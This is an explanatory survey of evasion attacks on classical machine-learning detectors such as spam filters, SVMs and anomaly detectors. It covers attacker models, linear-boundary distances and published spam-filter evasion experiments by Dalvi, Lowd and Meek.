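# Evasion attacks on support vector machines, anomaly detectors and clustering algorithms

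## Learned detectors and what it means to evade them

A learned spam filter is trained on emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It learns which words tend to appear in spam and uses them to score new messages. Spammers can find out how such filters work and see which of their messages get through. If the word "cheap" raises the score, a spammer can write "che4p", which people still understand but which isn't in the filter's vocabulary. The spammer can also add words that are common in ordinary mail. Changing a sample at test time so that a trained detector misjudges it is called an evasion attack. Malware and network intrusion detectors face the same problem, and studying it is a large part of adversarial machine learning.

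Evasion undermines an assumption behind most machine learning, that the training data and the data the system later classifies come from the same distribution, even if nobody knows what it is. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption stationarity. The usual test of a classifier, counting its errors on held-back data, depends on it. When a spammer rewrites his messages because of the filter, they no longer come from the same distribution as the training data, so the held-back error rate is a poor guide to how the filter will do against him. Statistical methods exist for training and test data that differ, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) points out that they don't necessarily help, since an attacker picks the difference that does the most damage.

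Image spam is an example of such a contest. Around 2005 or 2006 (accounts differ), spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with text-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which made them look rather like the puzzles that websites use to keep out spam bots, as Biggio and Roli (2017) remark in *Wild Patterns*. The next filters learned from visual features of the images. Image spam then declined, but it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the filters, because pictures also required more time and bandwidth from spammers than plain text, as Biggio and colleagues note.

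### From a message to a score

Software first converts a message into a list of numbers, the feature vector x, which the filter takes as input. In the simplest scheme, each position stands for one word of a fixed vocabulary and holds 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. If the detector examines programs instead, the numbers might count how often certain instructions occur. The set of all possible vectors is the feature space, and each message or program is represented by a point in it.

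A linear classifier gives every feature a weight and adds up:

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The vector w holds the weights, and the bias b shifts the total. The function g is the discriminant function. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) uses the convention that a sample counts as malicious when g(x) is zero or more and as legitimate when it is negative.

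Suppose a toy filter has the weights +2 for "cheap", +3 for "pills", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "attached", with b = −1. A message containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the filter blocks it. Misspelling "cheap" lowers the score to 2, but the message is still blocked. Also adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score to −1, so the message gets through while still offering pills.

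The points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the one with the widest gap, or margin, between it and the nearest training samples on either side. If we scale w and b so that g equals +1 and −1 at those samples, their distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

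Real data seldom separate cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to such data with what they called a soft margin. In its standard form, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here yᵢ is the label of training sample i, +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate, and ξᵢ measures how far the sample falls short of the margin. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes these shortfalls. A large C shifts the boundary to fit a few difficult samples, while a small C allows larger shortfalls on those samples so that the margin can be wider elsewhere.

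In the solution, the weight vector is a weighted sum of training samples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the coefficient αᵢ is zero for every sample that lies clear of the margin. The samples with a coefficient above zero are the support vectors, and the boundary depends only on them. There may be very few of them. Cortes and Vapnik mention a ratio of support vectors to training samples as low as 0.03 on a real problem.

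If one puts this sum into the formula for g, the training data enter only through dot products between x and the support vectors. That allows a substitution. In place of the dot product one can use another measure of similarity, a kernel k, which gives

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

A valid kernel equals a dot product in another space, usually a much larger one, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original space. In *A User's Guide to Support Vector Machines*, Ben-Hur and Weston show that for samples with two features, the kernel (x·z)² equals the dot product of the samples after each is expanded into the three values x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². This saves little computation with two features, but Cortes and Vapnik estimate that with 200 features and polynomials of degree four or five, the larger space may have a billion dimensions. The kernel gives the dot product without computing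 the coordinates in that space.

The kernel that matters most for what follows is the RBF (radial basis function) or Gaussian kernel:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two samples coincide and falls towards zero as the squared distance between them grows. Ben-Hur and Weston describe the resulting g as a sum of bumps, one centred on each support vector, pointing upwards at malicious support vectors and downwards at legitimate ones. The parameter γ sets the width of the bumps. Wide bumps overlap and produce a smooth, nearly straight boundary, while narrow bumps produce a boundary that closely follows the training data and leave g almost constant away from the data.

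The toy filter is linear and gives each word a fixed weight, so an attacker can lower the score of any message by 2 by adding "attached". With an RBF kernel, the effect of adding a word depends on which other words the message contains, so there is no single list of word weights for the attacker to use.

### Detectors that need no labelled attacks

All of this assumes that the designer has examples of malicious data, but there are none for a new kind of attack. Early intrusion detection systems relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks, and a slight change to the attack code was enough to evade them. Anomaly detection instead models normal data and flags whatever doesn't fit.

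The simplest such model is a sphere. Kloft and Laskov study a detector that computes the centroid of the training data, c = (1/n) Σ xᵢ, and flags any sample farther from c than a radius r. People have used this method widely in intrusion detection. With a kernel in place of the dot product, the sphere can correspond to a region of complicated shape in the original feature space.

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues describe a related method, the one-class SVM, in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. It looks for a small region that contains most of the training data by mapping the data into the kernel's feature space and separating them from the origin with the widest possible margin. Points on the origin's side of the boundary are outliers, and a parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the fraction of training samples that can fall there. The method needs no labels, which makes it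 attractive for security work, where normal traffic is plentiful and examples of future attacks don't exist. One test in the paper set ν to 5% and ran the method on images of handwritten digits, with the digits' labels added to the features. The worst outliers it found were mostly atypical or mislabelled.

Using either detector to catch intruders also assumes that unusual traffic is hostile, which is often false. A new application or a reorganised office network also makes traffic look unusual, so even accurate anomaly detectors tend to raise many false alarms.

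Clustering algorithms go further still and do without even a notion of normal. They sort samples into groups by similarity. Malware analysts use them to sort large collections of malicious programs into families, so that one analysis, or one signature, can serve for many files. Four algorithms recur in the research on attacks:

- k-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.
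- Single linkage starts with every sample as a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. The merges form a tree, the dendrogram, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the final clusters.
- Complete linkage builds its tree in the same way but measures the distance between the farthest members, which favours compact clusters over long chains.
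- DBSCAN looks for density. A sample with enough neighbours within a set radius is a core point, core points within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster along with their neighbours, and the leftover samples count as noise.

Clustering algorithms group samples without labelling them "malicious" or "legitimate". An attacker therefore has no label to evade, but can change which samples are grouped together.

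### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can flag a legitimate sample, which is a false positive, or miss a malicious one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate samples flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious samples missed. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If a network sensor scores a million connections a day and a hundred of them are attacks, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Ben-Hur and Weston make the same complaint about unbalanced data in general, and suggest averaging the success rates on the two classes. That average is not strict enough about false positives for a security system. At a false positive rate of 1%, the sensor produces about 10,000 false alarms a day,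 and even perfect detection adds only a hundred real ones. Operators may well switch such a detector off. Kloft and Laskov observe that an attacker can aim for that outcome by sending masses of junk that triggers alarms.

Moving the threshold on g reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a detector's false negative rate is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. To compare detectors fairly, one sets each threshold to give the same low false positive rate on legitimate data, then counts the malicious samples each detector misses. This method suits the study of evasion well because an attacker who alters only his own malicious samples doesn't change the legitimate ones. The false positive rate therefore stays the same, and the whole effect of the attack appears as missed detections.

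### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial examples

Evasion leaves the training data unchanged, unlike a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds or alters training data and so changes the detector.

Centroid detectors usually keep retraining on data they have recently accepted, because normal traffic changes over time. Suppose an attacker wants to deliver a sample A that lies outside the detector's sphere, which has radius r. He sends harmless data that lie on the line from the centroid to A, just inside the sphere. The detector accepts them as normal and adds them to its average, which moves the centroid slightly towards A. Under one simple update rule, each new point moves it by up to r/n, where n is the number of points in the average. After enough of these points, A lies inside the sphere and the detector accepts it unchanged. To evade the same detector, the attacker would leave the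 centroid where it is and change A until it resembled legitimate traffic, which researchers call mimicry.

The distinction depends on when the damage occurs, and a single email can cause both kinds. Spam padded with innocent words may evade today's filter. If recipients then mark it as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam and may misclassify legitimate mail that contains them.

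Early research on these attacks focused on spam. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied the evasion of spam filters. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed soon after. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in general, and in 2007 NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on the subject. Kloft and Laskov analyzed centroid detectors in 2010. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files against evasion, and Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient-based attack on SVMs and neural networks. By 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that deep networks for image recognition were vulnerable to very similar attacks.

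Szegedy's group called their altered images adversarial examples, and that is now much the more familiar term. They had not set out to study attackers. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to know which features of an image a network relied on, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer, and expected that change to be conspicuous. It was almost invisible. The two lines of work had thus arrived at related but different problems. For an original sample x, an altered sample x′, a distance d and a classifier f, they are:

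- adversarial example, as first defined: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- evasion attack: minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

In the second problem, the attacker can change a sample by at most d_max and tries to make its score look as legitimate as possible. Biggio and colleagues explain that a sample that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by slightly adjusting the threshold. A spammer's changes can also be visible, as long as the message still sells something. Biggio and Roli therefore consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Minimal changes measure a model's sensitivity, but they are less informative about how well it would withstand an attacker who can change more.

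Later usage has largely merged the two terms. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of attacks on image systems, calls evasion attacks "adversarial attacks". When the field began depends on how it is defined, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, gives both 2004 and 2013 as candidates. Biggio and Roli argue for the earlier date and have a stake in it because they did some of the early work, but the spam papers do describe evasion. In the broad sense, an adversarial example is the product of a successful evasion attack, whether the target is a deep network or a linear filter with a four-word vocabulary.

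## What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Evasion is one of several ways to attack a learned detector. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by their influence on training, the security violation they cause and how specific they are. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated the scheme with a spam filter, and much of the later research builds on the scheme.

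### The Berkeley classification

On the influence axis, an attack is either causative or exploratory. Causative attacks are the poisoning attacks of the previous section. For example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the first message is legitimate, it will let the spam through too. An exploratory attack does not alter training. It exploits errors that the detector already makes, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms.

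Both of these spammers commit an integrity violation, in which hostile samples get through as false negatives. An availability violation makes the system unusable for its owner. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined it as a large number of both false negatives and false positives, while the 2010 version stresses false positives. For example, a dishonest merchant might train a competitor's spam filter to block customers' orders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the detector. Biggio and colleagues' 2014 chapter gives the example of an attacker who sends a malware detector PDF files with features typical of a particular author. The detector's verdicts may reveal something about who wrote the files in its training set.

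An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. In a targeted attack, a spammer needs to get one particular message past the filter. In an indiscriminate attack, he tries variants of several campaigns and uses whichever gets through, though the number of attempts may get him detected.

In these terms, an evasion attack is an exploratory integrity attack, and it can be targeted or indiscriminate. Exploratory attacks on availability are rare. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to disrupt a service than attacking its learned part. One of their few examples is a flood of emails with pictures, which would tie up a filter that analyzes images.

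The 2010 paper also describes attacks as a game. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses how to produce the test data, perhaps after studying the trained classifier, and in a causative attack he also chooses how to corrupt the training data. The other two axes determine which errors count. In an integrity attack these are false negatives, and in a targeted attack they are errors on a few samples.

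### A model of the attacker

The classification describes types of attack but not how to test a filter against them. Studies of spam and of network intrusion each used their own criteria, which made the results hard to compare. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli therefore proposed a general procedure, which Biggio and colleagues summarise in the 2014 chapter. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, solves an optimisation problem to find the best attack under those assumptions, and simulates that attack before deploying the detector.

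The attacker's goal is a quantity to maximise or minimise, an idea that comes from Kloft and Laskov. A spammer might maximise the number of messages that get through, and a saboteur the number of errors of any kind.

The attacker may know any of five things:

- the training data, or part of them
- the features, meaning how the system turns an email or a packet into numbers
- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function
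- the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the weights of a linear one
- feedback, such as the labels the running detector gives to samples he sends

The attacker's capability covers whether he can alter training data, test data or both, how many samples of each class he can alter, and whether he can change the proportion of malicious to legitimate samples. It also covers which features he can change and by how much. Huang and colleagues point out that the sender of an email controls its text but not its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add. Some features also change together, so the attacker can't set each one independently.

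Huang's group distinguishes two ways of limiting an attacker. The attacker may insert a small number of samples with any content, or may alter any of the samples but only to a limited degree. Evasion research mostly uses the second limit.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

As already described, an attacker evading detection minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where x⁰ is the malicious sample the attacker would like to send. Biggio and colleagues add that the distance d should reflect the effort of making the changes, so its choice depends on the application. For spam, it might be the number of words changed. Further constraints describe how the attacker can change each feature. If a feature f can only increase, the constraint is x_f ≥ x_f⁰. This matters for malicious PDF files, where adding content is feasible but removing it isn't.

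The toy filter from the previous section shows the effect of both constraints. Its weights are +2 for "cheap", +3 for "pills", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "attached", with b = −1, so a message with "cheap" and "pills" scores 4. Let d be the number of words added, removed or misspelt. With d_max = 1, the spammer's best move is to misspell "pills", which lowers the score to 1, so the filter still blocks the message. With d_max = 2, he can also add "attached" and reach −1, which gets the message past the filter. With d_max = 3, he can misspell "cheap" as well and reach −3. If he can only add words, the lowest score he can reach is 1, so no budget is large enough to evade the filter.

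An older formulation instead minimises the cost d(x, x⁰) subject to g(x) < 0, the same form as the original definition of an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues trace this approach to Lowd and Meek, who looked for the lowest-cost sample that a classifier accepts. In the toy example, the lowest-cost solution has two changes and a score of −1. The operator could stop it by flagging every message that scores −1 or more. That would also flag every message with none of the four words, but on a real filter a slight shift of the threshold may add few false alarms. The spammer who makes three changes would score −3 and still get through, which is why the 2013 work minimises g. A low score also gives an attacker who has only an estimate of g some room for error.

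The two formulations are closely related. The smallest d_max that allows a negative score is the minimum cost, so a designer can get both answers by repeating the attack with increasing budgets. But they describe different attackers. One who minimises g will use his whole budget if doing so lowers the score further, even when each change makes his message less persuasive. Barreno and colleagues note that obfuscated spam may sell less, so a spammer who cares about sales would rather make only the changes he needs to evade detection.

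### Perfect and limited knowledge

Biggio and colleagues define two levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model, so he can compute g(x) for any sample and does not need feedback.

An attacker with limited knowledge knows the feature space and the type of classifier, but neither the trained model nor its training data. He can collect a surrogate dataset from the same distribution, for example by recording network traffic or gathering emails from another source. He trains a surrogate model on it and minimises that model's score ĝ(x) instead of the target's score g(x), within the same budget. If he can query the target, he should label his data with its answers instead of the true labels, so that the surrogate also learns the target's mistakes.

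"Perfect" is slightly misleading, because the 2014 chapter assumes that the attacker doesn't know the training set at either level. This assumption works for a linear SVM, where the attacker needs only the weights and the bias. But the score of an SVM with an RBF kernel is a sum over support vectors, which are training samples, so anyone who has the model also has part of its training data.

Even an attacker with "limited" knowledge has the right features, the right algorithm and data from the right distribution. An attacker who has to guess the features falls outside both definitions.

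### Three difficult cases

An attacker can gradually move the spherical anomaly detector described earlier because it retrains on the traffic it accepts. Barreno and colleagues analyzed such an attack in 2006 and classified it as a causative, targeted attack on integrity, even though the attacker never modifies the training files directly. A designer who plans to retrain a detector therefore can't assume that the attacker controls only test data.

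Spam filters that learn from their users' corrections are a less clear-cut case, because spam that evades the filter can become training data without the spammer intending it. Huang and colleagues add that users are less likely to notice and correct legitimate mail that the filter has hidden. Retraining can also work against the spammer, because perfect knowledge means knowledge of one trained model, and his copy is out of date after an update.

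The second case is an attacker who sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects his samples. If he also knows the features and the algorithm, he has limited knowledge with feedback; otherwise, neither definition covers him. He can't minimise g directly, because he can't tell an accepted sample that scores −0.1 from one that scores −10. The minimum-cost problem suits him better, because he can measure the distance from his original sample himself. How much he learns from a reply such as "Request denied" depends on what else he knows. According to Barreno and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know what type of boundary the detector uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes.

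As Huang and colleagues point out, the attacker has to send real emails or packets, not feature vectors. Several emails may map to the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no email.

An attacker's changes can also destroy a sample's malicious function. If a spammer deletes every mention of pills, or an altered program no longer runs, the detector is right to accept the result. Accepting a sample is a false negative only if the sample is still malicious, which the constraint d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max does not guarantee. Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changed words so that a spam message keeps its meaning, but this is an approximation, since one changed byte can break a program and a thousand added words may leave an advertisement readable. An experiment that counts every vector with a negative score as an evasion may therefore overstate the danger, unless its constraints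 rule out samples that no longer work. Later work on real files directly tests whether the altered samples still work.

### Is perfect knowledge a fair assumption?

Hardly any attacker has a copy of the trained model. Huang and colleagues warn that assuming an "omnipotent" attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and the data, can make an analysis too pessimistic. Biggio and colleagues concede the point in the 2014 chapter, but reply that the worst case gives a lower bound on the detector's performance under attack, because an attacker who knows less should do no better.

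Computer security also has a tradition of not relying on secrets. Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The spam filter they studied, SpamBayes, had freely available source code. Keeping the trained model secret is easier, but Barreno and colleagues doubted in 2006 that this helps much, since an attacker usually knows something about the training data. If every customer receives the same intrusion detector, an attacker who obtains one copy can test intrusions on it until one goes undetected.

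The lower bound on the detection rate is a good reason to test against an attacker with perfect knowledge, but it holds only for the stated distance, budget and constraints, and only if the attacker's search finds the true minimum of g. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the search may get stuck in a local minimum when the boundary is curved, which would make the measured detection rate too high. The bound may also be far below the detection rate against real attackers. Withstanding a thorough attack with perfect knowledge is some reason to trust a detector, but a detector that fails might still hold up against spammers who know much less. The 2014 procedure deals with this by repeating the evaluation at several levels of knowledge, which seems more useful than arguing over which level is realistic.

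### The NIST terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardise this vocabulary. For systems that classify or predict, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) keeps integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's goals. It replaces the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks with one between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage. Evasion belongs to the deployment stage and still violates integrity. Specificity is no longer a separate axis, though names such as "targeted poisoning" still indicate it.

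They list six capabilities: control of the training data, test data, model and source code; query access; and a limit on the attacker's control over training labels. Evasion requires control of the test data.

Definitions of the attacker's goals have changed a little. Barreno and colleagues treat training a filter to block one particular legitimate message as an attack on availability, because it causes a false positive. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to make the predictions the attacker wants, and includes targeted poisoning in that category, so the same attack would seem to be an integrity violation.

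The NIST report classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data, while a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two.

| What the attacker has | Biggio and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features, algorithm, trained model and training data | More than perfect knowledge requires | White-box |
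| Features, algorithm and trained model | Perfect knowledge | Gray-box |
| Features, algorithm and similar data | Limited knowledge | Gray-box |
| Only the detector's answers | Neither level | Black-box |

The NIST definitions, read literally, put perfect and limited knowledge in the same category, although only an attacker with perfect knowledge can compute the score he is trying to lower.

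## Linear classifiers: the cost of evasion and the number of queries

An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear classifier can use a single division to calculate the smallest change that evades it. An attacker who sees only accept-or-reject answers has to send test samples, and much of the early theory is about how many are needed.

### The distance to a linear boundary

Suppose a sample x has a positive score g(x) = w·x + b, and the attacker adds a change δ to it. The new score is g(x) + w·δ, so he reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). How small δ can be depends on how one measures its size. Three measures are common:

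- ℓ₁, the sum of the absolute changes to all features
- ℓ₂, ordinary straight-line distance
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any one feature

For each measure, there is a limit to how far a change of a given size can lower the score. Under ℓ₁, one unit of change lowers the score by at most the largest weight, so |w·δ| ≤ max|wᵢ| · ‖δ‖₁. Under ℓ₂, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. Under ℓ∞, no feature moves by more than ‖δ‖∞, so |w·δ| ≤ Σ|wᵢ| · ‖δ‖∞. The factor in front of the size of δ is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The attacker needs |w·δ| to equal g(x), and in each case some change reaches the limit exactly, so

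shortest distance to the boundary = g(x) / ‖w‖\*

The smallest change that achieves evasion under ℓ₁ alters only the feature with the largest weight. Under ℓ₂, it moves the sample in the direction opposite to w, and under ℓ∞, it shifts every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score.

Take g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8x₃ − 0.5x₄ − 1 and the sample (1, 1, 0, 0), which scores 2.

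| Measure | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 2 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ₂ | 2.43 | 0.82 | (0.32, 0.66, 0.27, 0.17) |
| ℓ∞ | 4.3 | 0.47 | (0.53, 0.53, 0.47, 0.47) |

A sample exactly on the boundary still counts as malicious, so the attacker has to go very slightly further. The three distances are in different units of effort, and the ℓ∞ figure is the smallest only because it ignores how many features change. In a filter with 10,000 features, the sum of the absolute weights can be very large even if every weight is small, so tiny changes to all the features can cancel a high score. (Some methods of training SVMs to resist evasion use the same dual norm.)

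The formula allows any change to any feature, but a spammer can't add 0.47 of a word. Suppose the four features are words that a message either contains or doesn't. Removing the first word brings the score to exactly 0, and the filter still blocks the message. Removing the first word and adding the third lowers the score to −0.8, which is enough to evade the filter. If the spammer can only add words, the score never falls below 0.7, so no evasion exists, even though the formula gives one at distance 1. Under constraints like these, the formula gives a lower bound on the attacker's cost, and the true cost may be infinite.

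Some changes also cost the attacker more than others. For example, a spammer would rather remove an adjective than the name of his product, even if the name has the larger weight. If changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ, the lowest-cost change under a weighted ℓ₁ distance alters the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

### A game between a spammer and a filter

A filter's designer can do the same calculation as the spammer and prepare for the result. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between the two. Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. For each word, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds up the logarithms as though the words were independent. The result is a linear classifier whose weights come from word counts.

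The spammer in this game gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and incurs a cost for each change. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than he would gain. Finding that set is NP-hard in general, because the knapsack problem is a special case, but rounding the word scores makes it manageable. If he can only add words, each at the same cost, he starts with the words that look most legitimate to the filter.

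The filter then adjusts by estimating how likely a spammer is to send each incoming message x′. It adds up the probabilities of the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′. If a message only just passes the original filter because it contains "attached", and would be typical spam without that word, the adjusted filter will probably block it.

Dalvi's group tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words in the first scenario, add words totaling up to 200 characters in the second, and replace up to 20 words with synonyms in the third. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

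| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paid by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

A spammer who added words got all their spam past the ordinary filter. Against the same attack, the adjusted filter did about as well as the ordinary one did without an attack. It also blocked no legitimate mail in the two word-adding scenarios, while the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages.

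These results depend heavily on what the spammer and the filter's designer know. The spammer knows the filter's word scores and the costs exactly but believes that the filter has not been adjusted to counter him. The designer knows the spammer's costs and assumes that he always picks the disguise with the lowest cost. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Their formula for the adjusted filter suggests that the defence may be fragile. A spammer who added a few more innocent words than he needed would no longer match the filter's model of him and would probably get through. So would one who sent blatant spam without any disguise, because the model assumes that he would have disguised it if the cost were low enough. The same assumption explains why the filter blocks less legitimate mail.

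They also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest decisions. When he could only add words, the two sides' strategies never stabilized. The innocent words he added became signs of spam, so he dropped them, and after a round without them they looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels but always stayed above that of the ordinary filter.

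### Finding a cheap evasion from yes-or-no answers

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights can still open an account with the email provider and see which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could achieve with this feedback. They assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any sample, and starts with one sample that the classifier flags and one that it accepts. The attacker also has a cost function that measures a sample's distance from his ideal sample x⁰.

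They called his task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds a minimum-cost accepted sample. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting samples. If the algorithm finds an accepted sample whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker needs only one such sample, so he doesn't have to copy the classifier accurately.

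For linear classifiers with continuous features, the search works by measuring the weights. The four-feature example illustrates this, with equal costs and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the accepted starting sample.

1. Start from the flagged sample (1, 1, 0, 0) and change one feature at a time to match the accepted sample. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the sample flagged. Setting x₂ to 0 as well gets it accepted, so x₂ must have a positive weight. Call that weight 1, since only the ratios between weights matter.
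2. Vary x₂ alone, halving the interval each time, to locate the boundary. It lies at x₂ = 1 when the other features are 0. One unit below it is the sample (0, 0, 0, 0), which must therefore score −1.
3. From there, move each of the other features until the answer changes. This happens at x₁ = 0.5, x₃ = −1.25 and x₄ = −2, so the weights are 2, −0.8 and −0.5.
4. Return to the ideal sample (1, 1, 0, 0), pick the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, here x₁, and lower it until the classifier accepts the sample. This takes a change of just over 1, as the distance formula predicts.

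Each measurement is approximate, but the attacker can make it as precise as they like with more queries. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε > 0 under weighted ℓ₁ costs.

With yes-or-no features, the attacker can't change a feature gradually, and even finding out whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek therefore avoided measuring weights. Their attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and lists how it differs from his ideal spam. He tries undoing each difference and keeps the change if the filter still accepts the message. He also tries undoing two differences while introducing one new one, and stops when neither move works.

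In the example, suppose the accepted message is (0, 0, 1, 1), which differs from (1, 1, 0, 0) in all four words. The attacker can put the first word back, because (1, 0, 1, 1) scores −0.3. Undoing any other single difference now gets the message blocked. But if he restores the second word, drops the third and removes the first again, he gets (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −0.5 and differs from (1, 1, 0, 0) in only two words, the minimum.

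The search doesn't always find the minimum, but it never ends with more than twice as many changes as necessary. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would lower the score by more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the attacker would have replaced those two with it. This guarantee requires that every change count equally and that the classifier be linear. If a filter can be an arbitrary logical formula, it might accept only two messages, and an attacker who knew one of them could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

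Lowd and Meek tried the second algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The filters were naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, better known as logistic regression, which is also linear but chooses its weights to separate the two classes. They used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker was mostly limited to changing 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack on naive Bayes changed 23 words and cost about 14% more than the minimum. The median attack on maximum entropy changed 10 words and cost about 17% more. No attack cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee.

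The number of queries was less encouraging for a spammer, with a median of 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. The worst run took almost 6.5 million. A list of only 1,000 words reduced the medians to between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker could not start because no exchange of words between his two messages changed the filter's classification, though he could have tried again with a different pair.

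### Good word attacks

Sending 100,000 test messages makes little sense for one spam message, but it could be justified if it produces a list of words that works for a whole campaign. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to study how spammers could find such lists. They measured an attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

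Without any test messages, the spammer has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words that were frequent in ordinary text but rare in spam did much better. With the best source text for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, though the news articles that gave the best list against naive Bayes gave the worst against maximum entropy.

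A spammer who can send test messages first finds two messages that differ by one word, one that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The blocked message is probably close to the boundary. He adds dictionary words to it, one at a time, and keeps each word that gets the message accepted. In a slower version, he ranks the words by testing them against words that count towards spam, and keeps the strongest.

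| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
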